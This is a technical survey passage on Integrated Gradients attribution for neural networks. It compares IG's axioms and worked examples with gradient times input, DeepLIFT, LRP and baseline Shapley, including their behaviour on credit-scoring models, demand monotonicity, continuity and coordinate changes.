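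The continuity condition is too strong as stated. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn wrongly assume that the Taylor approximations of a real-analytic model always converge everywhere between the baseline and the input. For the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) with baseline 0, they converge only when x is between −π and π. From x = 0 to x = 5, the output rises by 0.493, but the approximations of degree 1, 3, 5 and 7 change by 1.25, −1.35, 5.16 and −11.3. With only one feature, completeness makes the IG attributions equal to these changes, so IG itself violates the condition. The theorem still holds for models whose Taylor approximations converge. To cover the others, one can replace the Taylor approximations with polynomials whose values and slopes both approach the model's. Such polynomials always exist for smooth models on a bounded region.

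Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the 100-to-1 split more equitable than the even one, but which is fairer depends on what the attribution is meant to measure. Setting either feature to 0 makes the output 0, so the two are equally necessary, and an even split reflects this. IG measures how strongly the output responds to each feature as both grow together. Its split also depends on how an engineer encodes the data. If the model receives u = x₁¹⁰⁰ instead of x₁, it computes ux₂ and makes the same predictions, but IG now splits the output evenly. Affine scale invariance does not prevent this, because raising a feature to a power is not a change of units. The monomial rule is also the least independent justification for IG, since it takes IG's attributions for a basic class of functions as an axiom.

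### Consistency under rotation

Research on the inner layers of networks offers a different argument for the straight line. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) uses IG to measure how strongly features in one layer influence features in the next, and justifies this choice by stating that IG "uniquely satisfies" five properties: implementation invariance, completeness, sensitivity, linearity and consistency under coordinate transformations. The values in a hidden layer form a vector, and different sets of axes may describe it equally well. If one axis points straight from the baseline to the vector being explained, the two differ only in their coordinate on that axis, so that coordinate should get the whole attribution.

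This requirement excludes very little if a method may choose a new path for each set of axes. A coordinate that starts and ends at the same value never moves on a monotone path, so every monotone path method would satisfy it. The requirement is restrictive only if the method must keep the same path when the axes change. For example, a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) might move x₁ first and then x₂. In the coordinates u = x₁ + x₂ and w = x₁ − x₂, this path goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and then to (2, 0). If F = uw, then F and w are 0 at both ends, but the path attributes −1 to w and 1 to u. The straight line attributes 0 to both.

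The usual proof of uniqueness uses Friedman's theorem to conclude that any method with the other properties is an average over monotone paths. It then constructs a function for which every path that leaves the straight line gives a positive total attribution to the perpendicular directions. Positive totals cannot cancel in an average, so every path must be straight. The correction by Lundstrom and colleagues invalidates this use of Friedman's theorem, because the values in a hidden layer can fall as well as rise. Adding non-decreasing positivity as an axiom repairs this step.

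But the conclusion does not need Friedman's theorem. Linearity and dummy make each coordinate's attribution a linear function of the slope in that coordinate's direction, which we can think of as a weighted sum of the slope at different points. Suppose that these weights transform like the components of a vector when the axes rotate, as they do for a method that keeps its path. The coordinates perpendicular to the line must get zero attribution for every function, so their weights must be zero. Completeness then fixes the weights for the direction of the line and gives IG, because only an integral along the line gives the correct total for every function.

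How convincing this requirement is depends on the layer. Some layers have no natural axes, but a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the individual neurons natural axes. For input features the case for the requirement is weak, since few users need an explanation in terms of a mixture of age and blood pressure.

### Comparing the axiom sets

The four characterisations by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn exclude baseline Shapley for different reasons:

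| Characterisation | Methods considered | General axioms | Axioms that select the line | Why baseline Shapley is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Monotone path methods | Hold automatically | Symmetry-preserving, affine scale invariance | It averages several paths |
| Proportionality | All attribution methods | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity | Proportionality, affine scale invariance | It splits (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) into 170 and 46 |
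| Symmetric monotonicity | All attribution methods | Linearity, completeness, dummy | Symmetric monotonicity | Its per-unit attributions there are 34 and 46 |
| Monomials | All attribution methods | Linearity | Split by exponents, continuity | It splits x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ evenly |

Sarpong and Commey take the agreement between the characterisations as support for IG, but object that each characterisation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The objection is only partly right. The symmetry result assumes a single monotone path, but not that the path is straight. In the other three characterisations, the path follows from the axioms.

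Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, choose the path by optimal transport rather than by axioms. They first prove that, once a path is fixed, only the path integral satisfies a set of axioms. One of these requires feature i's attribution to depend only on its slope multiplied by its speed along the path, which comes close to assuming the answer. Optimal transport then moves a whole distribution of reference inputs onto the distribution of real data, minimizing the average squared distance moved. In the ideal case each input travels in a straight line from its own matched reference point, so the method reduces to IG with a different baseline for each input. The line is straight because the method minimizes squared distance, not because of any fairness requirement between features.

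Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single attribution method is best, and note that in cost sharing no method can have every desirable property. The choice between IG and baseline Shapley can depend on one axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi justify both methods with the same list of axioms, except that the list for IG includes proportionality, while the list for baseline Shapley instead includes demand monotonicity, which IG violates.

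## Relations to gradient times input, DeepLIFT and Shapley values

On a linear model with a baseline of zero, IG, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and baseline Shapley all give feature i the attribution wᵢxᵢ. On a deep network they usually differ. Two or more of the methods agree exactly on some nonlinear models between these two cases, and these models show which properties of a network make the methods differ.

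### Networks without biases

Gradient times input is IG with a zero baseline and a single step, so it is exact whenever the gradient at the input equals the average gradient along the line. One condition that guarantees this is homogeneity, which means that F(αx) = αF(x) for every positive α. Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives

α × ∂F/∂xᵢ(αx) = α × ∂F/∂xᵢ(x).

Cancelling α shows that the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to x, which gives IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ(x).

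Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove more generally that if F(αx) = αᵏF(x) for some k of at least 1, IG with a zero baseline is gradient times input divided by k. This is because the gradient at αx is αᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient at x, and the average of αᵏ⁻¹ for α between 0 and 1 is 1/k. For example, x₁x₂ has k = 2. At (3, 1), gradient times input gives (3, 3), so IG gives (1.5, 1.5).

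A typical network layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a ReLU. Scaling the input to the weights or the ReLU by a positive α scales the output by α, because ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z). The same is true of max-pooling and average-pooling, but not of adding biases. The raw scores of a network without biases are therefore homogeneous, although the softmax does not preserve scaling. The value entering each ReLU in such a network also keeps its sign as the input shrinks towards zero, so no ReLU switches along the line and the gradient that IG averages is constant. The one-ReLU network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) saturates only because of its two constants.

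Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases. They measured top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the five highest-scoring labels) and the average relative difference between gradient times input and numerically computed IG.

| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference from IG with biases | Difference without |
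|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The remaining differences come from the numerical integration. Hesse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal, which is fair for the first two networks, but ResNet-50's error rate rises by about a fifth, from 7.44% to 8.88%.

Homogeneity also keeps the predicted class the same when an image's contrast is lowered, because every score is multiplied by the same factor. In one test, ordinary AlexNet's accuracy dropped sharply at low contrast, while the accuracy of the version without biases did not change. But a network without biases must output 0 when every feature is 0, which may be wrong for the task. The shortcut also works only for a zero baseline. Deleting the biases of an existing network would change its predictions, so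 the method suits people who are training a new model, especially if they need attributions at every training step.

### A common formula

Backpropagation computes ∂F/∂xᵢ by multiplying the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along each route through the network from feature i to the output, then adding up the products. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) shows that several attribution methods do the same calculation but replace the slope with another number. Suppose a nonlinear function φ receives the value z at the explained input and z' at the baseline.

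| Method | Number used in place of the slope | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | φ′(z), the slope itself | xᵢ |
| ε-LRP | φ(z)/z | xᵢ |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | (φ(z) − φ(z'))/(z − z') | xᵢ − x'ᵢ |
| IG | The slope at each point of the line, with the whole sum then averaged over the line | xᵢ − x'ᵢ |

Here ε-LRP is the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, which adds a tiny number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

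For a ReLU, φ(z)/z equals the slope, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. Apart from the effect of ε, LRP is therefore the same as gradient times input on any ReLU network, with or without biases. If a network has no biases and φ(0) = 0, a zero baseline makes every z' and φ(z') zero, so DeepLIFT's ratio reduces to LRP's. Together with homogeneity, these results imply that all four methods agree on a network of ReLUs and linear layers without biases when the baseline is zero.

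LRP works poorly when φ(0) is not zero. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), has a slope of at most 1/4, but at z = 0.01 its value divided by z is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions on sigmoid networks, with the scores concentrated on a few features. They suggest that these large ratios are the reason.

### Why DeepLIFT only approximates IG

DeepLIFT and IG agree on a single unit, F(x) = φ(w·x + b), with any φ and any baseline. As the input moves along the straight line, the value entering φ moves at a constant rate from z' to z. The IG attribution of feature i is therefore

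(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × wᵢ × ∫₀¹ φ′(z' + α(z − z')) dα = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × wᵢ × (φ(z) − φ(z'))/(z − z').

The last fraction is DeepLIFT's ratio. By linearity, the two methods also agree on any weighted sum of such units, which is a network with one hidden layer and a linear output.

A second nonlinear layer breaks the agreement. Consider the earlier network g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) with baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 1). Along the line from baseline to input, the value entering the outer ReLU first falls from 0 to −1/3, because x₂ is rising while x₁ is still below its threshold, and then climbs to 1. The outer ReLU is therefore off for the first half of the line. DeepLIFT uses only the end values, 0 and 1, which give a ratio of 1, as if the unit were on all the way.

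Using the correct average slope for each unit would not solve the problem. The inner ReLU for x₁ is on for the last two-thirds of the line, and the outer one is on for the last half. Both are therefore on for the last half, so the average of the product of their slopes is 1/2, while the product of their averages is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. IG averages the product, while DeepLIFT multiplies 2/3 by 1, which is why x₁ got 1.5 from IG and 2 from DeepLIFT in the earlier test of implementation invariance.

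DeepLIFT can even lose completeness when a network multiplies two signals. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). With the same baseline and input, the output rises from 0 to 2. IG gives attributions of 4/3 and 2/3, which sum to 2. Combining DeepLIFT's ratios for the two ReLUs with the ordinary gradient of the product gives 2 and 2, which sum to twice the correct total. Such products occur in LSTMs, recurrent networks that use multiplication to control which information they keep.

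To compare the methods on trained networks, Ancona and colleagues removed random sets of features and correlated the change in output with the sum of the removed features' attributions. They repeated this for sets of different sizes, on classifiers of handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews. DeepLIFT was much faster than IG and usually approximated it well, but not on the LSTM. On a very shallow network for film reviews, all the methods gave the same results because the network behaved almost like a linear model. They also proved that none of these methods can predict the effect of removing every possible set of features unless the network behaves linearly.

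### Shapley values as an average over edges

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a group's earnings among the players. Baseline Shapley treats features as players and averages the effect of switching each one on over all n! orders. With two features, the attribution of x₁ is

½[F(x₁, x'₂) − F(x'₁, x'₂)] + ½[F(x₁, x₂) − F(x'₁, x₂)].

Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, describe Baseline Shapley as a path method with n! paths, one for each order of the features. Each path follows the edges of the box between the baseline and the input. Only one feature changes along each edge, so it receives the whole change in output, and no integration is necessary. Baseline Shapley therefore needs only the outputs at the corners of the box and works on models without gradients,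 such as decision trees. IG uses the points on the diagonal, so the two methods have only the baseline and the input in common.

Baseline Shapley depends only on the model's values at the corners, so replacing a feature with its logarithm or square and adjusting the model to match does not change the attributions, though it can change IG's. A model with n features has 2ⁿ corners, so exact calculation is practical only for small n or for models with a simple structure.

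The popular SHAP method, as its creators first defined it, instead averages the model's output over data that match the known features when a feature is missing. Sundararajan and Najmi applied this version to a linear model of diabetes that ignored seven of its ten features. It gave non-zero attributions to the ignored features, while baseline Shapley gave them zero, as IG would. The results below apply only to baseline Shapley.

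### From edges to the diagonal

Sundararajan and Najmi note that baseline Shapley attributions approach those of IG as features are split into smaller pieces, provided the model is smooth. The method divides each feature's movement into m equal steps, treats the resulting n × m "micro-features" as separate players, and adds up the Shapley values of each original feature's steps. With m = 1, this is baseline Shapley. With a large m, a random order mixes the steps so well that all features have completed nearly the same fraction of their movement at any time, which keeps the path close to the diagonal.

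For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with a zero baseline, two steps per feature give (175, 41), halfway between the earlier attributions from baseline Shapley and IG. With m steps per feature, x₁ gets 180 − 10/m and x₂ gets 36 + 10/m, so ten steps bring both attributions within 1 of IG.

For some functions, the number of steps m makes no difference. In the product x₁x₂, each pair of steps, one from each feature, contributes a small product that the Shapley value splits equally, so each feature gets half of the total for any m. In x₁²x₂, some terms involve two different steps of x₁ and one step of x₂. The Shapley value splits each of these terms equally among the three steps, so x₁ gets two thirds of it. These terms make up more of the total as m grows, so the share of x₁ rises from 1/2 towards 2/3.

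The game theorist Guillermo Owen proved a general result that explains the pattern. Suppose that each feature takes its input value with some probability and its baseline value otherwise, independently of the others. The expected output is a multilinear function of these probabilities. Call this function G. When every probability is α, the slope of G for feature i is the average effect of switching that feature on, given that each other feature is on with probability α. A particular set of s other features, and no others, is on with probability αˢ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ. Averaging this over α gives

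∫₀¹ αˢ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ dα = s!(n − 1 − s)!/n!,

which is exactly the fraction of orders in which those s features come before i and the rest come after it. Integrating the slopes of G along the diagonal therefore gives the Shapley value.

Baseline Shapley for F is IG for the multilinear function that has the same values as F at the corners of the box. If F is itself multilinear, the two functions are the same, so the two methods give the same attributions. The importing firm's spending, a × p × c, is multilinear, so the earlier attributions of about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1 are also its Shapley values. Adding terms that each depend on one feature, such as x₁³ or e^(x₂), preserves the agreement, because both methods attribute the whole change in such a term to its feature. Sun and Sundararajan prove the converse, that if the two methods agree for every baseline and input, the function must be the sum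 of a multilinear function and terms that each depend on one feature. The methods can still agree on other functions in particular cases, such as (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 1), where symmetry gives each feature half.

Ward and colleagues offer a geometric argument for products of two features, where attributions correspond to areas. The two routes along the edges of a rectangle lie on opposite sides of the diagonal and enclose equal areas with it, so their attributions average to that of the diagonal. With more features, each feature order and its reverse cancel in the same way.

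Computing Shapley values one layer at a time, as Deep SHAP does, can also break these guarantees. Deep SHAP's attributions for x₁x₂x₃ depend on the order in which the network multiplies the inputs, as do those of the LRP rule for Transformers. Sundararajan and Najmi show that at (1, 1, 1), with a zero baseline, multiplying x₁ by x₂ first gives attributions of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 instead of 1/3 each.

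### Worked cases

In the table below, all baselines are zero and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts a score into a probability. The last two functions are logistic models of financial risk from *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024).

| Function | Input | Gradient times input | IG | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | (3, 1) | (3, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| x₁x₂² | (1, 2) | (4, 8) | (1.33, 2.67) | (2, 2) |
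| (x₁ + x₂)³ | (5, 1) | (540, 108) | (180, 36) | (170, 46) |
| min(x₁, x₂) | (5, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| σ(3x₁ + 4x₂ + 5x₃ − 10) | (5, 5, 5) | About (0, 0, 0) | (0.25, 0.33, 0.42) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| σ(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃ − 10) | (2, 2, 2) | About (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1) | (0.67, 0.67, −0.33) |

For the cube (x₁ + x₂)³, with input (5, 1) and a zero baseline, moving x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 125, and moving x₂ then adds 91. In the other order, x₂ adds 1 and x₁ then adds 215. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 170 for x₁ and 46 for x₂. IG instead averages the slope 3(x₁ + x₂)² along the straight line from the baseline to the input. At a fraction α of the way along, the slope is 108α², which averages 36, so IG attributes 5 × 36 = 180 to x₁ and 1 × 36 = 36 to x₂.

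For the minimum, as in the earlier example at (1, 3), IG gives the whole output to the smaller feature and baseline Shapley splits it evenly. Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 for baseline Shapley, and interpret the negative number as a sign that x₂ lowers the minimum. This is a mistake, because raising either feature from 0 never lowers the output, so neither attribution can be negative. Their numbers would result from leaving a missing feature out of the minimum instead of setting it to 0. The output would then go from 0 to 5 and down to 1 in one order, and from 0 to 1 and stay there in the other. The attributions still sum to 1, so a completeness check would not reveal the error.

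In the first logistic model, any one of the three features is enough to bring the probability close to 1. Baseline Shapley therefore gives them almost equal credit, while IG divides it in proportion to their weights of 3, 4 and 5. In the second model, x₃ moves the probability in the opposite direction from x₁ and x₂. Both methods give x₁ and x₂ together more than the entire change in probability, and IG gives them more than Baseline Shapley does. Gradient times input is nearly useless for both models because the probability has levelled off at the input.

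### Differences on tabular and credit models

Toy functions can exaggerate the disagreement, so the methods should also be compared on fitted models. In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo trained ReLU networks on 10,000 simulated data points. In their first simulation, the true function was a sum of five terms with one feature each, so IG and baseline Shapley would agree exactly on it. The network only approximated this function, and the two methods differed slightly on 100 test points. The second simulation included interactions such as max(x₅, x₆) and |x₇ + x₈|. The differences were larger, but most of them were already present in the true function. The researchers judged them "not excessively big" and recommended baseline Shapley mainly for convenience, because it also works on decision trees.

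Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, compared the methods on a public credit-scoring data set that includes how often each borrower paid late. The methods gave similar attributions for one borrower and a small neural network. Chen then used a second model, built so that a payment 90 days late always raises the risk at least as much as one 60 to 89 days late, and so on for shorter delays. The methods again gave similar results for borrowers with up to two late payments in each range of delay, with one important exception. For a borrower with two payments over 90 days late and one 60 to 89 days late, baseline Shapley gave the longer delay a smaller attribution per payment. This could lead the borrower to think that longer delays matter less.

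IG cannot make this mistake, because its attribution per payment is an average slope, and in this model the slope for the longer delay is never smaller than the slope for the shorter one. Chen illustrates the difference with log(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂) at (4, 1), where x₁ counts the more serious late payments. IG gives about (3.2, 0.7), or 0.8 and 0.7 per payment. Baseline Shapley gives (2.7, 1.3), or about 0.7 and 1.3 per payment. The first payment of either kind raises the output steeply and later ones add little, so baseline Shapley gives more credit per payment to the feature with fewer payments. Because IG averages slopes, if it gives a longer delay less credit per payment than a shorter one, the model must violate the intended order. Chen found this in the ordinary neural network.

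Chen and colleagues used the same data set and a borrower with nine late payments and an overdrawn credit line. IG and baseline Shapley both ranked the credit balance as the most important single feature and late payments as the most important group, but the amounts differed. Under both methods, the total attribution of late payments fell when one of the 30-day delays became a 60-day delay, although the borrower's record had become worse. A version of the Shapley value that treats all late payments as one player fixed this fault.

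The largest divergence between baseline Shapley and the straight-line method comes from an experiment by Ward and colleagues at the credit-software company Zest AI. They generated 600 points in two clusters along a diagonal, trained an ensemble of decision trees on them, and explained 20 points on the same diagonal. Their straight-line method was Generalized Integrated Gradients, which extends IG to trees. At first both methods gave the two features equal credit. They then added training points spread over the whole square, but kept the original 600 as baselines. With 100 extra points, baseline Shapley gave the first feature more than twice the credit of the second at some inputs. With 200, it gave up to six times as much, while the straight-line attributions changed relatively little.

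Ward and colleagues conclude that the straight line is usually safer, because the edge paths pass through corners with little training data, where the model's output may be arbitrary. The advice is reasonable for models with such gaps, but their experiment does not quite demonstrate it. The extra points made the model more accurate away from the diagonal, so the baseline Shapley attributions changed because of something the model had correctly learned. The straight-line method was more stable because it hardly evaluated the model in that region.

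## Properties that integrated gradients lacks

IG does not satisfy demand monotonicity, although Baseline Shapley does. Under this axiom, if a model's output never decreases as a feature increases, then increasing that feature alone must not decrease its attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi take the axiom from cost sharing, where a customer who orders more should not receive a smaller bill.

### When a larger feature gets less credit

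Chen repeats a counterexample from the economists Friedman and Moulin, F = x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂) with a baseline of zero. For positive inputs, F rises whenever either feature rises.

| Input | Output | IG | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| (3, 1) | 0.75 | (0.1875, 0.5625) | (0.375, 0.375) |

Raising x₁ from 1 to 3 with x₂ fixed at 1 increases the output by half but reduces the IG attribution of x₁ by a quarter. The slope for x₁ is x₂²/(x₁ + x₂)², which depends only on the ratio of the features, so it is constant along any line from zero. It is 1/4 on the line to (1, 1) and 1/16 on the line to (3, 1). On the second line, x₁ therefore changes by three times as much, but at a quarter of the slope. Baseline Shapley changes x₁ along edges of the box, and raising x₁ extends those edges without moving them, so the extra distance can only add to the attribution.

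Suppose F is a risk score and x₁ counts an applicant's late payments. The applicant makes two more late payments and the score gets worse, but the attribution to late payments is smaller than before. A reader could easily conclude that the extra late payments did no harm.

Chen ran a similar test on a neural network trained on credit data, adding one payment 30 to 59 days late to a borrower's record. The predicted probability of default fell by 0.015, which is a flaw in the model. The feature's IG attribution also fell, while its baseline Shapley attribution rose. Neither change revealed the flaw, because an IG attribution can fall in a sound model, and the baseline Shapley attribution would have risen in a sound model too.

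Chen defends IG on the grounds that it satisfies weaker, average forms of monotonicity. Under one of these, which is close to non-decreasing positivity, a feature's IG attribution is never negative if the feature is above its baseline value and the output never falls as the feature rises. This guarantees only the attribution's sign, so it is compatible with the drop from 0.25 to 0.1875.

Other average forms compare two features. In one of Chen's examples, a science programme gives more weight to an applicant's mathematics score than to an equal verbal score. IG gives mathematics at least as much credit per point if both scores have the same baseline value. For F = 4.5x₁ − x₁² + 4x₂ − x₂² at (2, 2), the attributions with a baseline of (0, 0) are 5 and 4, or 2.5 and 2 per point. With a baseline of (1, 0), they are 1.5 and 4, or 1.5 and 2 per point, which reverses the order. Baseline Shapley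 gives the same numbers here, so the reversal comes from the baseline.

For an applicant whose record has changed, Chen suggests using the old record as the baseline. From (1, 1) to (3, 1), only x₁ changes, so it receives the whole increase of 0.25. This works, but it explains the change in the score rather than its level. Chen also argues that demand monotonicity is sometimes undesirable, using the example of a risk score with a ceiling. That argument fails because Chen compares the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2), which differ in both features, and the axiom applies only when a single feature changes.

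### Why no cost-sharing rule has every property

The same numbers look worse as bills, because under the Aumann-Shapley rule participant 1 could cut its bill from 0.25 to 0.1875 by ordering more than it needs, while participant 2's bill would more than double.

A cost-sharing rule can't satisfy demand monotonicity without giving up an axiom on IG's list. Sundararajan and Najmi's lists of axioms for baseline Shapley and IG come from Friedman and Moulin's theorems about cost sharing. Adding demand monotonicity to the axioms that the lists share leaves only the Shapley-Shubik rule, which is baseline Shapley with a baseline of zero. Adding proportionality instead leaves only Aumann-Shapley. These two rules divide costs differently, so no rule can satisfy both lists.

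Without linearity, a rule can satisfy both demand monotonicity and proportionality. If a cost depends only on total demand and never falls as that total grows, a participant's proportional share never falls as its own demand grows. A rule could therefore use proportional shares for such costs and Shapley-Shubik for all others. A linear rule cannot combine the two methods this way, because its shares for functions of sums determine its shares for all other costs.

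Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest using the more distinctive axioms to decide when IG is preferable. By that standard, IG is a poor choice for showing applicants how their explanations change as they improve one feature at a time. It is better suited to comparing the per-unit effects of two features within a single prediction, where baseline Shapley can rank a longer payment delay below a shorter one.

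### Jumps in the attributions

IG can reverse its explanation of a ReLU network's output when the input barely changes, which an explanation should not do. Lundstrom and colleagues use F = |x₁ − x₂| with baseline (0, 0), which two ReLUs can compute. At (1, 1.01), x₂ is the larger feature along the whole line, so the attributions are −1 and 1.01. At (1, 0.99), the output is still 0.01, but the attributions are 1 and −0.99. The attribution of x₁ changes by 2 however close together the two inputs are, so IG is not continuous in the input, and therefore not Lipschitz continuous.

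Feng and colleagues examine max(x₁, x₂) because it arises naturally in ReLU networks. With a baseline of zero and positive features, IG attributes the entire output to the larger feature. (Their printed condition for x₁ to receive credit, x₁ + x₂ > 0, should be x₁ > x₂.) If a lender scores applicants by the worse of two debt measures, an applicant with measures of 1 and 0.99 would learn that only the first counted, while one with 0.99 and 1 would learn that only the second did, which is hard to defend as a fair allocation. Baseline Shapley attributes 0.505 and 0.495 to the first applicant's two measures, and it is continuous whenever the model is, because it uses only the outputs at the corners of the box.

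Sarpong and Commey nevertheless argue that IG is continuous because the gradient is integrable, and *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) also states that IG is always continuous. Integrability guarantees only that the integral exists. For IG to be continuous, moving the line slightly must change the slopes on only a small part of it. This holds when the line crosses kinks at isolated points. It can fail when the line runs along a kink, as the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) does for both functions above.

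Moving the baseline off the kink removes the jump but can leave a very steep change. For |x₁ − x₂| with baseline (0, 0.01), the attribution of x₁ is −1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (1, 0.99). Networks without biases are the worst case for a zero baseline, because all their kinks consist of lines through zero. IG then equals gradient times input, so the attributions can jump wherever the gradient does.

For smooth models, Lundstrom and colleagues prove a bound. Suppose that the slope for feature i never exceeds M in size, that the gradient is Lipschitz with constant L, and that feature i ranges over an interval of length r. Then IGᵢ is Lipschitz with a constant of at most

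M + rL/2.

If the input moves by a distance d, the factor (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) changes by at most d, which contributes at most Md. The point at fraction α of the line moves by αd, so the slope there changes by at most Lαd. The average change in slope over the line is therefore at most Ld/2, and multiplying this by the largest possible distance r gives the bound's second term. For x₁x₂ on the unit square, M, L and r are all 1, so the bound is 1.5. With a baseline of zero, the true constant is about 0.71.

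*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) analyses the stability of IG for a single-layer model, again assuming a differentiable activation. Replacing ReLUs with softplus meets this requirement, but L grows as softplus approaches the ReLU, which weakens the guarantee.

Small responses inside a network can also build up. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for attribution on molecules, reports that IG was unfaithful on some examples of two of its test patterns. In one pattern, an atom outside the motif slightly perturbs an activation in another atom once α is large enough, and the disturbance spreads from there. In the other, a similar chain ends at the output and produces a spike in the gradient. The dummy axiom does not prevent this, because the network does respond slightly to the outside atom.

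Continuity also has a drawback, even for smooth models. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* proves that no continuous method can always point users towards a change that gets them the result they want. For example, a user who wants to lower e^(−x²) should raise x at x = 1 and lower it at x = −1, but IG with a baseline of 0 gives −0.63 at both points. A method that gave the right direction at both would have to switch sign somewhere between them, and a continuous method can do so only by passing through zero, where it gives no direction. The value −0.63 is still correct as a contribution, since moving x from 0 to either point lowers the output by 0.63, but the sign of an attribution doesn't reliably show which way to change an input.

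### Local sensitivity against complete totals

A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of its input space. Some users expect an attribution to describe only the region that contains the input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, call a version of this property weak dependence. It requires the attributions to be constant within a region and to depend only on the weights and bias of the linear function there, and the plain gradient meets both requirements.

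Srinivas and Fleuret prove that weak dependence is incompatible with completeness. For completeness in the usual sense, this is almost immediate, because if the output varies within a region, attributions that sum to F(x) − F(x') must vary too. The conflict remains under their much looser definition, which requires only that the change in output can be computed from the input, the baseline and the attributions at both points. A linear function of D features has D + 1 parameters (D weights and one bias), but an attribution has only D numbers. Different linear functions must therefore share the same attributions, which cannot determine which function's output is correct. The exceptions are networks without biases and cases where the input and the baseline lie in the same region.

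Their example for IG uses the slopes 1 and 3 when both features are at most 1, and the slopes 3 and 1 when both are larger. With a baseline of zero, the attributions are:

| Input | IG attribution of x₁ | IG attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

All three inputs lie in the second region, where the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore find the first two rows counterintuitive. Their function is 0 everywhere else, which makes it discontinuous, so no ReLU network computes it. But the network

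x₁ + 2ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 3x₂ − 2ReLU(x₂ − 1)

gives exactly the same attributions at these inputs, so the example does not depend on that defect.

Writing the function this way also suggests the best reply. The network adds a term that depends only on x₁ to one that depends only on x₂. At (1.5, 1.5), these terms are 2.5 and 3.5, so x₂ contributed more to the output of 6, even though a small change in x₁ would have more effect there. Contribution and sensitivity are different quantities, and one list of numbers can't represent both, so a user who needs both can look at the gradient alongside the IG attributions.

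Srinivas and Fleuret instead extend the list to include the biases. For a ReLU network,

F(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ × ∂F/∂bⱼ,

where bⱼ is the j-th bias. The "full-gradient", which consists of the input gradient and the bias terms, satisfies both properties and needs no baseline. For the one-ReLU network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, it gives 1 to the outer constant, 0 to the inner one and 0 to the input. That is accurate, but it would not help someone who wants to know what x did. It also gives up implementation invariance, since two networks can compute the same function with different biases.

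For images, they combine these terms into one map, FullGrad, which they admit cannot have both properties. When they blackened the pixels that each method ranked least important in ImageNet photographs, the output changed less with FullGrad than with IG or three other methods.

### The same model in other coordinates

Affine scale invariance does not extend to logarithmic scales. For F = x₁x₂ between (1, 1) and (e, e²), the output rises by e³ − 1, or about 19.09. In the original features, IG gives

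(e − 1)(1 + e²)/2 ≈ 7.21 and (e² − 1)(1 + e)/2 ≈ 11.88.

Now let the model take u₁ = ln x₁ and u₂ = ln x₂ as inputs, so that the same function becomes e^(u₁ + u₂). The inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 2). Because the function depends only on u₁ + u₂, IG splits the rise in the ratio 1 to 2, giving 6.36 to u₁ and 12.72 to u₂. The straight line in the logarithms is the curve x₂ = x₁² in the original features.

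This matters in ordinary data preparation, where an engineer can take the logarithm of income either before the network or inside its first layer. The predictions are identical, but the IG attributions differ. Implementation invariance doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to networks with the same inputs. Baseline Shapley gives attributions of 7.21 and 11.88 in both versions.

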